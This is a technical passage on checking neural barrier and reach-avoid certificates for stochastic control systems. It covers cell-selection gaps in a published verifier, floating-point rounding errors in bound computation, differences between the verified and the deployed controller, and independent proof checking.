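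A verifier doesn't have to overestimate a certificate network with ReLU activations, because the network is linear on each of finitely many polyhedra and its gradient is constant on each one. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses interval bounds to find one polyhedron on the boundary of the set that the system is supposed never to leave. The algorithm then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the boundary, and a solver or an optimizer checks the direction of the drift in each polyhedron. The condition it checks is both necessary and sufficient, so a true violation proves that the system can leave the set. For SDEs, the kinks between the polyhedra would add local time, which this condition does not include.

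*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) is the closest deterministic counterpart to training on bounds, and zero loss is again a proof. It represents sets as zonotopes, in which every quantity is expressed in terms of shared variables between −1 and 1. On the cell from 0.5 to 0.9 of the small example, x = 0.7 + 0.2b, with a single shared variable b. The control is then −1.4 − 0.4b and the drift is −0.7 − 0.2b, so the computed range of the drift is its true range. Multiplying the drift by V′ and bounding the b² term separately gives an upper bound of −0.09 on GV, the same as the averaged McCormick bounds.

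Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that their method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. For an eight-dimensional linear system, it took 1 second. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checks by a solver, took 48 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. On a two-dimensional system with an exponential term, however, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and their method took 19.

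The largest benchmark has nine dimensions and took 1.1 seconds, while the five-dimensional SDE took 32 hours, but the two problems are very different. For a four-dimensional linear benchmark, the fastest network had no activation function, so the certificate was linear and its gradient was constant. Deeper networks succeeded on the same system in only 30% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings.

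A deterministic barrier certificate B needs to decrease only on the surface where B = 0. If B decreases everywhere on that surface, a path without noise cannot cross the surface upwards, so the program can discard every cell in which B has no zero. A noisy path can cross any level upwards, even where B decreases on average. A proof for an SDE therefore needs the decrease condition throughout the region between the target and the unsafe set, and the cells have to fill that region, not just cover a surface in it.

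## How a cell-by-cell check can leave states unverified

A bound computed on one cell holds only for the states in that cell, so a cell-by-cell check is a proof only if the cells that pass cover every state where the theorem requires the inequality. For the decrease condition, that region often depends on the values of V, and its edges rarely line up with the edges of the cells. The rule that selects the cells can therefore leave out some of these states even when every computed bound is correct.

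### Cells that cross a level

Neustroev and colleagues require GV to be negative wherever V ≤ β outside the interior of the target. For their claim about staying, they also require it inside the target wherever V ≥ α_S. Their verifier, as printed, bounds GV only on the cells C with

V_low(C) > α_S and V_up(C) ≤ β,

where V_low and V_up are the computed bounds on V over the cell. A cell with values of V on both sides of β fails the second test. The verifier skips it, although the theorem needs a decrease at its states with V ≤ β. (The analysis of this rule and the examples below do not come from a published source.)

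Suppose we claim level β = 4 in the small example and one cell runs from 1.8 to 2.2. On this cell x² lies between 3.24 and 4.84, so the rule skips it and leaves the states from 1.8 to 2 unchecked. We can fix this by checking the cell, which passes because interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on GV of about −4.8. The guarantee then stays at 0.91. If we don't check the cell, we can claim only level 3.24. In the proof, we then stop the path before it enters the unchecked states, and the guarantee falls to 1 − 0.36/3.24, or 0.889.

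The published algorithm automatically lowers the level for this cell because the cell touches the unsafe set. But the level can also cross cells that do not touch the unsafe set. Suppose one such cell runs from −1.9 to −1.7, where V lies between 2.89 and 3.61. This cell does not lower β, and the verifier skips it because it crosses level 3.24. The states from −1.8 to −1.7 are then unchecked, so the check supports a level of at most 2.89, which gives a guarantee of 0.875.

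In general, if the smallest V_low among the cells skipped for being too high is below β, the check supports only that value instead of β. The verifier has already computed these bounds, so the correction takes almost no extra computation. However, it can lower the guarantee a lot if V is steep or the cells are large.

### A low basin outside the target

The test V_low > α_S can cause a worse problem. It is meant to exempt states deep inside the target, but it doesn't check whether a cell is in the target, so it exempts any cell where V may be low. The theorem allows no such exemption outside the target.

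Consider the system

dX = −X(1 − X²)(1 − 3X²) dt + 0.5·X(1 − X²) dW,

with the usual start, target and unsafe sets, and the certificate V(x) = x²(1 − x²)². The drift and the noise both vanish at 0, 1 and −1. A path that settles at 1 therefore stays outside the target forever. The drift pushes the state away from 0.577 on both sides, so from 0.6 it pushes towards 1. For this certificate,

GV = −V·(14.25x⁴ − 9x² + 1.75),

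and the bracket is always at least 0.32. So GV is negative everywhere except at 0, 1 and −1, where it is zero. Outside the target, the decrease condition fails at just two states.

With cells of width 0.1 and exact bounds on V, the published formulas give α_S = 0.0098, β_S = 0.113, α = 0.148 and β = 24.6. V is zero at 1, so the verifier skips the cells on either side of that point. Every cell it checks passes once the bounds on GV are tight enough. The algorithm would then report a reach-avoid probability of at least 99.4%, and a 91% probability of staying in the target.

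The true reach-avoid probability is 54%. The exact method used earlier applies here, with V⁴ as the derivative of s, and it shows that 46% of the paths from 0.6 settle towards 1 without ever reaching the target. (Continuing the drift and the noise as straight lines outside the verified region again meets the paper's Lipschitz assumption, and no path from the start set gets that far.)

The paper's definition of the certificate correctly excludes this V, so the error is in the selection of cells. The proof also assumes that every state with V ≤ β_S lies in the target. But the verifier compares V with β_S only on cells that touch the target's edge, so it would miss the basin around 1.

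A correct rule for reach-avoid skips a cell only if the whole cell lies in the target's interior or V is above β throughout it. Under this rule, the cell from 0.9 to 1 must pass the check, but it cannot, because GV is zero at 1. Kong and colleagues use a stricter rule, checking every cell that touches the region outside the interiors of the target and the unsafe set, regardless of the value of V.

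The conference paper by Neustroev and colleagues prints the same selection rule as the extended version. The rule may be a misprint. The conference paper also gives the width of a cell as the width of the region divided by the number of dimensions, where it must mean the number of cells per dimension. The software may well select more cells than the formula does. According to the notes to the code, the result files list each run's random seed, running time, outcome and final epoch, but not the cells, so they don't show which cells the software selected. The published certificates may all be valid, and a rerun with the corrected rule would show whether they are.

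### Edges of the sets

Cells that cross the boundary of the start, target or unsafe set need similar care. If an inequality must hold on a set, the verifier has to check every cell that the set touches. If the states in a set are exempt from an inequality, the verifier can skip only the cells that lie wholly inside that set.

In the small example, a cell from 0.5 to 0.7 partly overlaps the start set |x| ≤ 0.6. Including it raises α from 0.36 to 0.49 and lowers the guarantee from 0.91 to 0.88. Counting only cells wholly inside the start set would give α = 0.25 and a guarantee of 0.94, which this certificate does not support for a start at 0.6. Placing a cell edge at 0.6 avoids both problems. If the start set is a disc, no grid of boxes matches its edge, so smaller cells can reduce the loss in the guarantee but not remove it.

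A cell that crosses the edge of the target may fail the check only because of the part inside the target, where GV need not be negative. For a cell from 0.4 to 0.6, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on GV of +0.09, although GV is at most −0.25 on the half outside the target. If GV is negative on the edge itself, splitting always resolves such a failure eventually, because GV is continuous and is therefore negative throughout any small enough cell that touches the edge.

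The edge has to be part of the region where GV must be negative. Suppose that outside the target the system follows

dX = −(X − 0.5) dt + 0.5(X − 0.5) dW for x > 0.5,

and its mirror image for x < −0.5. With V = x², GV equals −(x − 0.5)(1.75x + 0.125), which is negative at every x above 0.5. The levels 0.36 and 4 would give a guarantee of 91%. But the distance X − 0.5 is a geometric Brownian motion, which never reaches zero, so a path from 0.6 never enters the target.

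The proof fails because GV comes arbitrarily close to zero near the edge, which leaves no margin ε. A strict inequality guarantees a margin only on a closed and bounded set, and the set of states strictly outside the target is not closed because it excludes the edge. Both frameworks therefore state the condition for all states outside the target's interior. In this example GV(0.5) = 0, so the cell from 0.5 to 0.6 fails no matter how many times the verifier splits it.

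Checking a finite list of cells also gives a numerical margin. For the three cells that proved the decrease condition earlier, the largest upper bound on GV was −0.03, so ε = 0.03 is a proven margin. It limits the mean time until the path stops to at most 0.36/0.03 = 12, whereas the exact margin gives a bound of 1.44. This works only if the bounds on GV are strictly negative, so Neustroev and colleagues treat a bound of exactly zero as a failure, and Kong and colleagues require every bound to be at most a small negative number, −ε_gen.

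### Rounding errors in the bounds

So far we have assumed that the computed bounds are correct, but computers round, and rounding affects even the edges of the cells. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. If one cell ends at 0.3 and its neighbour starts at 0.1 + 0.2, there is a gap about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ wide between them. A program avoids such gaps by storing each dividing point once and using it for both cells.

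Errors in the bounds themselves are harder to avoid. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits, and suppose that GV at some state is

1 + 0.004 + 0.004 − 1 − 0.005 = 0.003.

Working from left to right, the computer rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with −0.005, so the computed value satisfies the decrease condition even though the state violates it. Adding the two small numbers first gives +0.005, so the result depends on the order of operations.

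Outward rounding makes interval arithmetic reliable despite these errors. After every operation, the program rounds the lower end of the range down and the upper end up. In the example, the upper end is 1.01, then 1.02, then 0.02, and finally 0.015, while the lower end finishes at −0.005. The resulting range contains the true value of 0.003, and the state does not pass because the upper end is positive.

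Another sound method is to compute in the ordinary way and then add an allowance that provably exceeds the error. A textbook result says that adding n numbers, in any order, gives an error of at most about

(n − 1)·u·(sum of their absolute values),

where u is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision, the 32-bit format common in machine learning, and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. For 64 numbers of size 1, the bound is 0.00024 in single precision and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ in double precision.

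Errors of this size hardly matter for the levels. If α and β in the small example were each off by a millionth, the guarantee of 0.91 would change by less than a millionth. The sign of GV is more sensitive, because a tiny error can make a state where the system never moves look like one where V falls. Training directly on the bounds also tends to leave small margins. Kong and colleagues' loss function stops penalising a cell once its bound on GV reaches −ε_gen. If ε_gen exceeds the rounding error in that bound, GV is still negative on the cell.

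Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate the conclusions of real verifiers. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier that passes the problem to an optimisation solver, on image classifiers. For 82 of 320 combinations of an image and a way of running the network, they found a slightly altered image that the network misclassified, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such misclassification.

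Bound propagation is loose, which gives some protection against such errors. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, which propagates linear bounds, on 32 images of handwritten digits and a borderline version of each. MIPVerify accepted all 64 images, while CROWN accepted 29 of the originals and none of the borderline versions. In the small example, the interval bound on a cell of width 0.01 at the edge of the target is too high by 0.01, far more than any rounding error. But looseness doesn't guarantee a correct result, because the overestimate can be zero on some cells, and Jia and Rinard also got a wrong result from CROWN when they could choose the network.

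They also warn against ad hoc margins, such as verifying a slightly stronger property than the one claimed. Some networks amplify rounding errors, so a margin that is large enough for one network may be too small for another. The margin has to come from a proof about the particular network.

Some bound-propagation tools, such as the verifiers DeepZ and DeepPoly, account for rounding by tracking upper and lower rounding bounds through the network. Opinions differ about CROWN. Jia and Rinard had reported a failure, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, still count it among the methods that correctly bound the exact network.

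This matters for SDE certificates because Neustroev and colleagues compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library that includes CROWN. The library's *Examples* documentation calls the bounds "guaranteed", but that does not establish that the program rounds outward. The library runs on PyTorch, whose standard operations round to the nearest floating-point number. Unless users confirm that auto_LiRPA corrects for this, they should add a proven allowance for rounding error or recompute the final bounds with outward rounding.

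### The controller that actually runs

Outward rounding produces correct bounds on the network as computed in real arithmetic, but the machine runs a rounded version. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that idealised models and common exchange formats hide the final program's number types and optimisations. The paper studies tools that analyse the network's code directly. These tools scale poorly to large networks, so practitioners have returned to idealised models or relied on testing.

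Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is correct for a network in exact arithmetic can be wrong about the deployed network. The deployed network's rounding error depends on the order of additions, which may change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on some systems varies from run to run. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding gives a range that contains the deployed result if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. If the order differs, the deployed result can lie outside that range.

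In a test on networks built to behave differently in different computing environments, all eight verifiers missed a fault that appears only when the number format changes. Since the networks were built for this purpose, the test does not measure how often ordinary networks have such faults.

For a neural certificate, the problem affects only the policy. V never has to run on the deployed system, so we can treat it as the exact mathematical function defined by its stored weights. The policy does run there, but the certificate may tolerate its errors. Suppose the actual input in the small example differs from −2x by at most η. Then GV rises by at most 2|x|η. With η = 0.2, GV is still at most −0.05 everywhere outside the target, so the 91% guarantee holds.

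A verifier can account for this by widening the control range by η at both ends before computing the drift. The proof requires only that the input stay within η of the verified policy at every moment, so it also covers a program whose rounding varies from run to run. The textbook error bound holds for every order of addition, so the verifier can use it to set η without searching for the worst order. If a network has huge weights that nearly cancel, η will be large and the check will correctly fail.

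The bound depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format used in machine-learning hardware, u is about 0.4%. If the hardware also added the 64 numbers in this format, the error bound would be about 16 instead of 0.00024, which is too large to prove anything. Some fast convolution methods, such as the Winograd algorithm, replace plain sums with operations that need their own analysis. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

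They also describe a way to remove the discrepancy. If all weights and neuron outputs are multiples of fixed step sizes, every exact result is a multiple of a known number. As long as the error is less than half that number, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The verified and deployed networks then compute the same function, although training such networks is harder.

### Solvers, bugs and proof checkers

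Verifiers that rely on a general-purpose solver inherit its errors. dReal's tolerance can produce a false counterexample but not a false proof. Mixed-integer solvers, which MIPVerify uses, normally compute in rounded arithmetic and can produce both. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that such numerical errors can lead a verifier to accept a faulty network, while sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have this weakness. Jia and Rinard describe exact solvers that use fractions and conservative ones that round in a safe direction, but when they wrote, nobody had applied either to neural networks.

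Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Jia and Rinard mention that MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, had occasionally given wrong answers on large benchmarks. One way to look for mistakes is to run the verifier on cases with known answers. These should include networks with violations that random sampling is unlikely to hit, since a faulty verifier may still catch the obvious ones. For SDE certificates, one such case is V = x²(1 − x²)² with the system above. Any program that accepts it has skipped cells that it needed to check. Passing these tests does not show that a verifier is free of mistakes.

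Independent proof checking reduces the amount of software that has to be correct. The verifier writes out its final list of cells and bounds, and a smaller program checks the list. LeanDojo's *Verification Certificates* describes a format for such lists for α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting. Each entry gives a box inside the original region, the lower bounds the verifier computed there, and a threshold for each bound. An entry counts as verified if at least one bound is strictly above its threshold.

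Even if every cell in a list passes, the proof is incomplete if the cells don't cover the whole region. In the small example, the cells from 0.5 to 0.7, from 0.7 to 1.2 and from 1.3 to 2 all lie in the region and pass, but they leave out the states between 1.2 and 1.3. Adding the widths reveals the gap, because they total 1.4 and the region is 1.5 wide. The bounds must also be correct. Comparing a stored bound with a threshold does not test this, so the checker has to recompute the bounds from the weights, preferably with separate code and outward rounding.

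Recomputing the bounds usually takes much less time than finding the certificate, because the checker bounds each final cell only once. Even a careful checker that takes a tenth of a second per cell would finish the five-dimensional certificate of Kong and colleagues in less than ten hours, whereas training took nearly 32 hours.

A proof assistant goes further, because it checks every logical step of a proof. LeanDojo's *Verification* describes tools for one such system, Lean. They include soundness theorems for part of bound propagation, which show that a checked bound holds, and they explicitly label results from outside programs such as α,β-CROWN as trusted without proof. For an SDE certificate, the theorems would also have to cover the formula for GV, including its second derivatives, and the proof that the inequalities imply the stated probability. Otherwise a checker could confirm every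 bound using a formula for GV that omits the mixed derivatives, and the certificate could still be false.
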